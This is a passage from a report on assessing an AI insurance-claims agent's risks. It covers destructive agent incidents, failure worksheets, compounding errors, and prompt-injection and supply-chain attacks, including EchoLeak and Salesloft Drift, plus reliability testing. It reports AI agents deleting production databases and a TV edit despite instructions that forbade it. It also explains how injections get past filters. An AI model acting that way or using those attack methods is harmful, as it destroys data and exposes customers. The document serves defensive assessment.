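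PocketOS's ordinary backups disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so Crane helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything from emergency copies it keeps elsewhere, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

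Another organisation might not get its data back. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked Railway to recover it, as it had for PocketOS. The reply called the two situations very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps copies for that event. In July 2026, the Russian-language article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Agents can also delete other kinds of data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a television series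 weeks before release.

Nobody knows how common these events are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage. A count of public reports also can't give a rate without the number of agents in use, but it does suggest that the Replit and PocketOS cases were not isolated.

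In both cases, the agent's access allowed an action that its written instructions forbade. An assessor should therefore record what the agent's logins can do, regardless of the instructions in its prompt. Large deletions are usually obvious at once, but small ones can go unnoticed until the backups have expired. If an agent deletes a few old policies and the insurer keeps backups for 30 days, a claim made on the 40th day reveals the loss too late to restore the policies from backup.

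### Errors passed between agents

Some organisations divide a task among several agents, so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, the agents criticised one another's views, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Adding agents to review work can therefore spread errors as well as catch them.

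*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because components that all work as designed can still produce an accident together. The possible failures also change if the agents belong to different organisations, for example if the claims agent negotiates with a garage's agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some failures on Cemri and colleagues' list, such as losing a shared conversation history, no longer arise in this case, but new ones appear because each agent has its own client and private information. A worksheet for a single insurer's agents would miss these new failures.

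### The arithmetic of chained steps

Even a single agent passes its own results from step to step. If each step is right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. At 99% per step,

0.99⁵ = 95% and 0.99²⁰ = 82%.

The claims agent has five steps, so about 49 claims in 1,000 would contain a mistake. If every mistake led to a harmful error, each step could go wrong at most about once in 5,000 times for the agent to stay below the insurer's limit of 1 in 1,000.

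The formula overestimates the number of faulty claims if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes, as Anthropic says Claude often does. If it corrects 80% of them, each step leaves an uncorrected mistake 0.2% of the time, and five steps leave about 10 faulty claims in 1,000 instead of 49. The formula also overestimates if mistakes cluster in the same difficult claims. In the extreme case, the agent gets all five steps wrong on the same 1% of claims and makes no other mistakes, so only 10 claims in 1,000 are faulty.

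In other ways the formula understates the problem. It counts a claim with one wrong step the same as a claim with five, but an early mistake can make later steps wrong too. If the agent finds the wrong policy, it will check the wrong cover, make the wrong decision and explain it in a misleading letter. If mistakes are independent, 1,000 claims contain 50 wrong steps. If the first mistake in a claim makes every later step wrong, they contain about 148. The number of faulty claims is still 49, but they are often worse, and harder to spot because the later steps agree with one another.

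The 99% may be too high if the insurer measured each step separately on tidy inputs, because in real work the later steps receive longer and messier material. If accuracy fell by one percentage point at each step, from 99% at the first to 95% at the fifth, only 86% of claims would be processed without a mistake.

### The worksheet

An assessor can start from the general version below. Its times are estimates based on the documented cases, or reasonable guesses where no case gives a time.

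| Failure | How it happens | Documented case | How it shows | How long it can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong output | The model writes likely text that is false | ChatDev's chess program | Often no sign until someone uses or checks the result | Until a check or complaint, possibly for ever |
| Loss of accuracy over long inputs | Software drops old text, or irrelevant text misleads the model | Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 (a related software fault) | Forgetfulness, repetition, outdated facts | 15 days in that case |
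| Wrong or failed tool call | The agent sends a wrong value, or the tool breaks | Repeated failed logins in Cemri and colleagues | An error in the log, or nothing if the tool accepts the value | Minutes for an error, weeks for an accepted value |
| Lower quality after a provider's change | The provider alters servers, software or settings | Claude, August 2025 | Slightly more complaints, with no clear pattern | About a month |
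| Runaway cost | The agent repeats a task that it can't finish | 63 incidents cited in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* | Rising token use, stuck tasks | Until an alert or the monthly bill |
| Destructive action | The agent's access allows more than its task needs | Replit, 2025; PocketOS, 2026 | Missing data, a stopped service | Seconds for a whole database, months for a few records |
| Errors passed between agents | A later agent accepts an earlier one's mistake | The confident estimate made without real evidence | Results that agree with one another but not with the facts | Until someone returns to the original material |

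The assessor then fills in the worksheet for each step of the component. If the insurer reviews decisions every 20 working days, the worksheet for the claims agent's second step, finding the policy, might look like this.

| Failure | What could happen in finding the policy | Hidden until |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong output | The agent picks another customer with the same name | A complaint or the next review |
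| Long input | It takes an expired policy number from an old email in the chain | A complaint or the next review |
| Tool call | The search times out and the agent concludes that the customer has no policy | Someone notices more refusals for "no policy" |
| Provider's change | The agent starts misreading a few policy numbers | Perhaps a month later |
| Runaway cost | It repeats a failed search hundreds of times | A spending alert or the bill |
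| Destructive action | Nothing, if the login can only read; otherwise it might overwrite a record | The customer next makes a claim |
| Errors passed on | The next three steps all use the wrong policy | Someone compares the email with the policy |

The fourth step, paying or refusing, has different dangers because the agent now acts outside the insurer.

| Failure | What could happen in paying or refusing | Hidden until |
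|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong output | The agent refuses a valid claim with a convincing reason | A complaint or the next review |
| Long input | It pays the plumber's first estimate and overlooks the correction | The customer complains, if the payment is too low |
| Tool call | A payment times out and the agent sends it again | Staff next compare payments with claims |
| Provider's change | It refuses slightly more claims than before | Someone examines the refusal rate |
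| Runaway cost | It retries payments that had in fact gone through, at up to £500 each | The daily payment total looks wrong |
| Destructive action | It sends money to a wrong account and can't recall it | The right customer asks for the money |
| Errors passed on | A wrong decision enters the finance department's ledger | The department revises its estimates |

Several entries depend on a customer complaining. A customer who is paid £200 too little will probably complain, but one who is paid £200 too much may not. The complaints the insurer receives would then suggest that the agent tends to underpay, even if it overpays just as often.

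The entry "nothing, if the login can only read" needs particular care. Crane would have written something similar about a token for managing web addresses. Before accepting such an entry, the assessor should have someone use that login to try to change a record on a test copy of the database that shares nothing with the live one.

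## Attacks through the component and its suppliers

An ordinary claims program stores a customer's email or forwards it to a handler, and the email's contents don't change what the program does unless the program has a bug. The claims agent reads the same email to decide what to do next, then searches policies and sends payments with the insurer's permissions. Anyone who knows the insurer's email address can therefore write to a system that can send the insurer's money. An attacker can also get in through a supplier, by stealing a connected service's credentials or tampering with software on the path to the model.

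### Prompt injection

An attacker can plant a prompt injection in an email, an attached invoice or a web page that the agent opens. The instructions can be ordinary prose, so a virus scanner would not detect them.

The weakness arises because the insurer's instructions, the policy record and the customer's email reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence sets the instructions apart, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining prompt injection*. Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could run as a command. Developers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that no comparable safeguard works reliably on natural language. The insurer can require a date field to contain a date, but it can't ban requests from emails, because customers write to request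 something.

Developers can label outside text and train the model not to follow instructions in it. This helps, but the model still has to interpret the label along with everything else, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Developers can also add a filter, a separate program that blocks text resembling an attack. A strict filter would stop a genuine customer who writes "please ignore my last email and pay the plumber instead", while a lenient one would let more attacks through. Attackers can also keep rewording their text until it passes the filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that broke 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

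Better filters make a large difference. Anthropic attacked its browser agent with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attempts succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. But few specialists expect the rate to reach zero. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that the problem may never be fully solved.

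### Success rates against recent models

The security company Gray Swan developed one of the main prompt injection tests with Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI institutes. According to TechFeed, it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, in which a model writes code, uses tools or controls a screen. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, and 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. The figures for the older Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. It also reports that in some cases the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

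OpenAI reports separate results for attacks typed into a chat and attacks hidden in content that an agent reads. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks and 3.77% of the hidden ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). By October, the rates for GPT-6 Sol were 0.01% and 2.87%, calculated from the scores in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The rate for hidden attacks is the relevant one here because the claims agent reads emails from outside. It is not comparable with Anthropic's rate because the two companies used different attacks.

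Even for a single model, the rate depends heavily on the attacker and the setting. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. Against an attacker that adapts to the target, the figure was 7.03% in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. All 200 attempts against the older Opus 4.6 failed in one coding environment. When it controlled a graphical screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards, VentureBeat reported in February 2026.

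The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but by the usual 95% standard, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios. Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained a stronger automated attacker because its latest models had already mastered the common tests. In November 2026 the security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its tasks are closer to an insurer's work than those in most tests.

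The insurer can't treat these rates like its agent's ordinary error rate, because attackers choose their targets and try again, whereas errors fall on whichever claims are difficult. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 350 emails. A supervisor might notice 350 strange emails in a day, but not if they were spread over six months. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it, and 100 false claims at £500 each would cost £50,000.

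### Three conditions that are dangerous together

Since the insurer can't rule out a successful injection, it should limit the damage one can do. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) applies a test he calls the "lethal trifecta". A system is at risk of data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. If any one of these is missing, an attacker can't use the model to steal private data, even if the model obeys every planted instruction.

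The claims agent meets all three conditions.

| Condition | In the claims agent | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Policy records with names, addresses and bank details | High, because the agent can't check cover without the policy |
| Exposure to untrusted text | Customers' emails and attachments | Prohibitive, because reading them is the agent's job |
| A way to send data out | The replies it writes | Low, because most replies can follow a template |

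The insurer could most easily remove the agent's ability to send information out. The agent would choose a decision, an amount and a policy clause from fixed lists. An ordinary program would put them into a template letter and send it to the address already on the policy record. Customers would get duller letters, and a handler would have to write the unusual ones. The insurer would also have to remove any other way for the agent to send information out, such as a tool that opens web pages. If the agent's login gave access only to the policy in the current claim, a route the insurer had overlooked would expose one customer's details instead of everyone's.

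Willison's test covers theft of data, but an attacker may want a payment instead. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the last condition to include any action that changes something, and advises that no agent meet all three conditions without human supervision. The claims agent fails this stricter test even if its replies come from templates, because it pays claims.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for such design changes. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a system of six agents in 14 ways. Although the agents' prompts contained protective instructions, the attacks made 67% of the agents exceed their role at least once. Four design changes, including limits on each agent's tools, reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. This was one researcher's test of one system, so the insurer shouldn't expect the same percentages.

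### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's data. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they are allowed to read. If an employee received the email and later asked Copilot about a subject it mentioned, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its hidden instructions and expose private information to an outside server. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

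Copilot met all three conditions, although its means of sending data out was easy to overlook. It couldn't send emails by itself, but the software that displayed its answers could contact outside servers automatically. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, another for outside links and a list of approved websites, and the researchers got past all of them. An assessor listing the ways data can leave a component should therefore include whatever other software does with the component's output.

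SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The fix was in place in May, and Microsoft and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, as Reddy and Gujral note, so many were at risk. Microsoft found no evidence that any attacker had used the flaw, and no business is known to have lost data.

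Willison had seen similar weaknesses in a dozen products, where the theft happened when the user clicked on a link, but EchoLeak required no click. Customers could do little about it, because Microsoft knew of the flaw for about four months before they did. They could have reduced their possible losses only by letting Copilot read less. Microsoft has since reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, though this means losing some useful answers.

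### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

An attacker who obtains a component's credentials does not need to deceive its model. Drift, owned by the software company Salesloft, is a chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It held tokens for those businesses' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records, so that it could send information from its conversations there. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from many of these accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

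The attackers took business contact details and the text of support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse. Google also found that the attackers had used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

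Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the attackers' access on 20 August by revoking Drift's tokens. The login company Okta said the attackers had tried to use a token for its account and failed, because Okta accepted such connections only from approved network addresses. To a customer without this restriction, the theft would have looked much like normal traffic from an approved supplier.

Mandiant, a Google company, traced the intrusion to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, where the attackers had been active from March to June. An insurer assessing Drift in July could have tested the chatbot thoroughly and found nothing wrong. The insurer would have learned more by asking how Salesloft protected its tokens and what each token gave access to.

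### A compromised package: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program call many companies' AI models in the same way. Organisations also use it as a gateway, so it often has access to keys for several providers. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. They had gained the access they needed through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when building the package.

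The malicious versions searched computers for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent what they found to the attackers. An engineer at the research company FutureSearch discovered the attack after a bug in the malware crashed a computer. FutureSearch later counted nearly 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. The number of organisations that downloaded the malicious versions is much less certain, because one company's automated systems can download a package many times. The recruitment company Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected, but this is a single victim's estimate.

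PyPI blocked the package the same day. LiteLLM's developers said that users of their official ready-made installation were not affected, because it fixes the version of every package it installs. This is the same precaution as pinning a model's version. Programs that automatically fetched the newest version that morning did not have this protection.

The attack also shows how a common-cause failure could occur. Suppose the insurer uses LiteLLM to switch from its main model to a fallback from another provider. If LiteLLM leaks both providers' keys, the insurer has to revoke them and cannot use either model until it installs new ones, even though the providers have separate owners and data centres.

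### The inventory an assessor should demand

After attacks like these, an organisation first needs to know whether it is affected, so an assessor should ask for an inventory that lets staff find out the same day.

| Entry | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Provider, exact version, source and any alias | Do we use the model with the newly discovered flaw? |
| Packages | Name and exact version, including packages that other packages install | Did we install a malicious version of LiteLLM? |
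| Connectors | Each linked service and what it can read, change or send | Could Drift read our customers' records? |
| Credentials | Who holds each token or key, what it permits, when it expires and who can revoke it | Which keys must we replace tonight? |

The inventory should describe the credentials but not contain them, or it would become a valuable target for thieves. The permissions column needs to be checked against the system itself, because owners don't always know what their tokens can do, as the accidental deletion at PocketOS showed.

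Standards for AI bills of materials, such as the G7's minimum contents, cover the first two rows well. Two common file formats already have fields for much of this information. CycloneDX, from OWASP, can record a model's design, training data, measured performance and known limits. It can also list outside services, whether they require a login and what kinds of data they receive. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added sections for AI and datasets in 2024, with fields for training, limitations, safety risks and the use of sensitive personal information.

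These formats cover permissions less well. They are mainly meant to describe what a system consists of, so a supplier could deliver a complete file that lists the payment service but not how much the agent may pay or who can revoke its access. The insurer should request the connector and credential entries separately. It can fill in many of them itself, since it issues the logins for its own policy database and payment system.

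A bill of materials also can't reveal a flaw that nobody has found yet. EchoLeak, for example, worked even though every part of Copilot was genuine. A monthly list would have missed the LiteLLM versions that were available for only part of a day, so the insurer needs a new list each time it rebuilds its software.

### The threat in proportion

Most attackers still use older weaknesses. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), published on 24 November by officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the officials said that good security practice, modern approaches such as zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the network) and careful technical controls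 can prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen.

The attacks are faster and cheaper than before, but they exploit old weaknesses. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent with very basic instructions found and exploited an SQL injection flaw within 90 minutes. Developers have known for decades how to prevent such flaws. The NCSC also said that the activity is noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It warned that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, which is a good reason to keep the list of credentials current.

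The statement concerns attackers who use AI, mostly against ordinary systems, so it is not evidence that prompt injection is rare or easy to stop. It does suggest that an insurer with unpatched servers and old passwords should deal with those before paying for an elaborate injection filter. Ordinary precautions also limited the damage from the Drift and LiteLLM attacks, whereas customers exposed to EchoLeak had to rely on Microsoft.

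A week later, the NCSC warned more urgently in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

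That advice can conflict with the lesson of LiteLLM, where the organisations that updated fastest were the ones at risk. The insurer can install fixes for known security flaws within hours and hold back routine package updates for a few days, which would have been long enough to avoid both malicious LiteLLM versions.

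## Testing reliability before adoption

The insurer has to run the claims agent on past claims to measure how often it fails before letting it handle live ones, because a list of possible failures doesn't show how often they will happen. Public test scores are a poor substitute, because they come from other people's tasks and usually from a single attempt at each. Rabanser and colleagues advise organisations to build their own evaluations. In August 2026 NIST proposed a method for doing so, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

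### Choosing the test claims

The insurer needs two sets of past claims. A random sample of recent claims shows how often the agent goes wrong in ordinary work. But a kind of claim that makes up one in 5,000 will probably not appear in a random sample of 3,000, so experienced handlers should also pick a set of rare and awkward claims. These might include an email that reports two losses, a policy that lapsed the day before the leak, a blurred photograph of an invoice, and a claim written in Polish. The insurer can find faults quickly with this second set but can't use it to estimate the error rate in ordinary work, because the handlers deliberately chose hard claims.

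Every test claim needs a correct answer. For the awkward set, two handlers can decide each claim independently and a third can settle disagreements. For the random sample, the insurer can start from the decision it made at the time, although some of those decisions will be wrong.

The insurer should set aside the test claims before anyone starts improving the prompts, and keep them out of that work. If staff adjust a prompt until the agent passes a set of claims, they have shown only that it passes those claims. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the EU, lists tuning on the test cases among the most common and most damaging mistakes. The same rule applies to any cut-off the insurer chooses. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in organisations,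 uses one set of cases to choose the score above which an answer can skip human review. It then tests that score, unchanged, on 375 other cases.

### Running the test

The agent should run in a copy of the insurer's systems with a dummy payment service, so that mistakes cost nothing. It needs the same model version, prompts, tools and settings as it will have in live work. The insurer runs the random sample once, as the customers wrote it, and puts the awkward claims through a longer procedure, adapted here from Rabanser and colleagues:

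1. Run each claim five times without changing anything. Where they could, the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Results still varied, partly because of how servers share out and round their calculations.
2. Run five rewordings of each email that keep its meaning. The researchers had a language model write theirs in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences.
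3. Change the format of the data. The policy database might return its fields under new names, or write 14:00 as 2:00 PM.
4. Make the tools fail. The researchers injected faults such as timeouts, server errors and incomplete data into 20% of calls.
5. Ask the agent after each claim how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it decided correctly.
6. Compare the log of every run with the insurer's rules, even if the decision was right. An agent that pays a valid claim without checking the policy has broken a rule, and next time the claim may not be valid.

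A person should check the rewordings, because a rewording can make a question easier. One of the study's published examples turns a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands into an easier one about Paris. The full log of each run is also worth keeping. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found that a small variation in a task could make an agent's whole strategy break down even though the agent had the knowledge it needed. A record of final decisions alone would not show where that happened.

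The fault test in the study was milder than the 20% suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retried a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent saw a fault only if all three retries failed, which happens in

20% × 70% × 50% × 30% = 2.1% of calls.

In the test, calls that failed permanently never reached the tool. The test therefore didn't include the fault that could make the claims agent pay twice, where the payment goes through but the confirmation doesn't arrive. The insurer should test for that fault by injecting it.

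### The Princeton study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and divided them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether the agent uses the same mix of actions each time |
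| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether time and cost stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
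| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two public sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer, and succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. τ-bench is closer than GAIA to settling claims, but only 26 of its 50 airline tasks were usable because earlier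 researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Over 24 months of model releases, agents' accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

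Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, though this must be partly because the fault test was mild. Rewording caused more trouble. On Princeton's results dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96. Each score is the agent's accuracy after rewording divided by its accuracy before, which can make a serious decline look small. If rewording reduces the claims agent's accuracy from 95% to 90%, it scores about 0.95 even though its errors have doubled. An insurer should compare the error rates instead.

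Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind that matters most to an insurer.

The gains in reliability look small partly because of how reliability is scored. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than most of the others, because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. Weak agents therefore already score fairly high, which leaves less room for improvement.

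The researchers acknowledge several limits. The two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they ran each set with only one design of agent software. A language model judged the safety results. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, and setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

The study's scores also went out of date quickly. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, and the newest of their models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April and May. An insurer choosing among newer models in December 2026 can reuse the study's method but not its scores.

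### Calculating consistency

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at that task. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Suppose two agents both decide 90% of claims correctly. The first always fails the same tenth of claims and always gets the rest right, so p is either 0 or 1 and its consistency is 1.0. The second fails any claim one time in ten. For every claim p is 0.9, and its consistency is

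(2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

The first agent is easier to manage. If it fails only on claims that report two losses, a test will soon reveal the pattern, and the insurer can send those claims to its handlers and leave the rest to the agent. The second agent's failures have no such pattern, so someone would have to check all 1,000 of the day's claims to find the 100 wrong ones. Two customers with identical losses might also get opposite decisions, which would be hard to defend.

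The first agent loses this advantage if its failures share no recognisable pattern. The second is also easier to improve. Running each claim three times and taking the majority decision would reduce its errors from 10% to about 3%, if the runs are independent, but would not help the first agent.

The study's earliest version miscalculated this measure by scoring any task with mixed results as zero. Its scores, from 30% to 75%, were in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected scores on the dashboard run from 0.55 to 0.87, and a reader comparing the two versions could easily mistake the correction for progress. Even at 0.87, between 14% and 20% of tasks must have produced mixed results.

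The number of runs also affects the score. With five runs, the second agent would by luck get 59% of claims right in all five, and those claims would look perfectly consistent. Its score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64. An insurer comparing two agents should therefore run both the same number of times.

### Measuring confidence

If an agent's reported confidence indicated which of its decisions were likely to be wrong, it could pass those claims to a person. This requires both calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, the insurer groups claims by reported confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The calibration score is 1 minus that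 average. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An agent that gets 90% of claims right and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which claims to check. Suppose a second agent with the same accuracy reports 99% confidence on every claim it gets right and 10% on every claim it gets wrong. Its calibration score is slightly lower, at 0.98, but its discrimination is perfect, so a handler who checked only the low-confidence claims would catch every error. The second agent also has the higher Brier score, 0.999 against 0.91, where the score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

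Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination scores on the dashboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest score. Higher accuracy therefore does not guarantee that an agent can identify its own mistakes. The insurer should not let the claims agent choose which claims to refer to a person until it has measured the agent's discrimination.

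### Whether more capable models will be reliable anyway

An insurer still has reason to measure an agent's consistency as models get more accurate, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and one that does well on a standard test may do badly when the wording changes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they argue that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect. Agents remain far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making the tasks harder.

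The consistency formula implies that measuring consistency separately is useful at 90% accuracy but adds little at 99.9%. If average accuracy is a, consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². At 90% accuracy, it can therefore lie anywhere from 0.64 to 1. The minimum rises to 0.96 at 99% accuracy and 0.996 at 99.9%, which leaves almost no variation to measure.

In an article on their study, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach this. They concede that their trend, extended in a straight line, would bring perfect reliability within three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

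The insurer's limit of 1 harmful error in 1,000 claims is at the bottom of their range. An agent that met this limit on ordinary claims would almost have to handle them consistently, but it might still fail when the emails or the data changed. Either way, the insurer would have to test the agent to know whether it met the limit.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three close variants.

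The best five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then used six attempts at each question to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times out of four, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

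Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Testing each question once would find the consistent failures fairly reliably but could easily miss the intermittent ones.

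The most useful finding for an insurer whose customers send photographs is that mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning did little to reduce these mistakes. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from low to high, its 16-out-of-16 score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. The claims agent's test should therefore include plenty of photographs, with a separate error rate for them.

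These percentages don't predict how often a model will fail in ordinary work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of mostly older models had failed, and they tested single answers rather than agents using tools. There is also no human figure to compare with the 86%. People answered about 91% of the original questions correctly on one try without tools, but they were not asked to repeat the questions or answer the variants.

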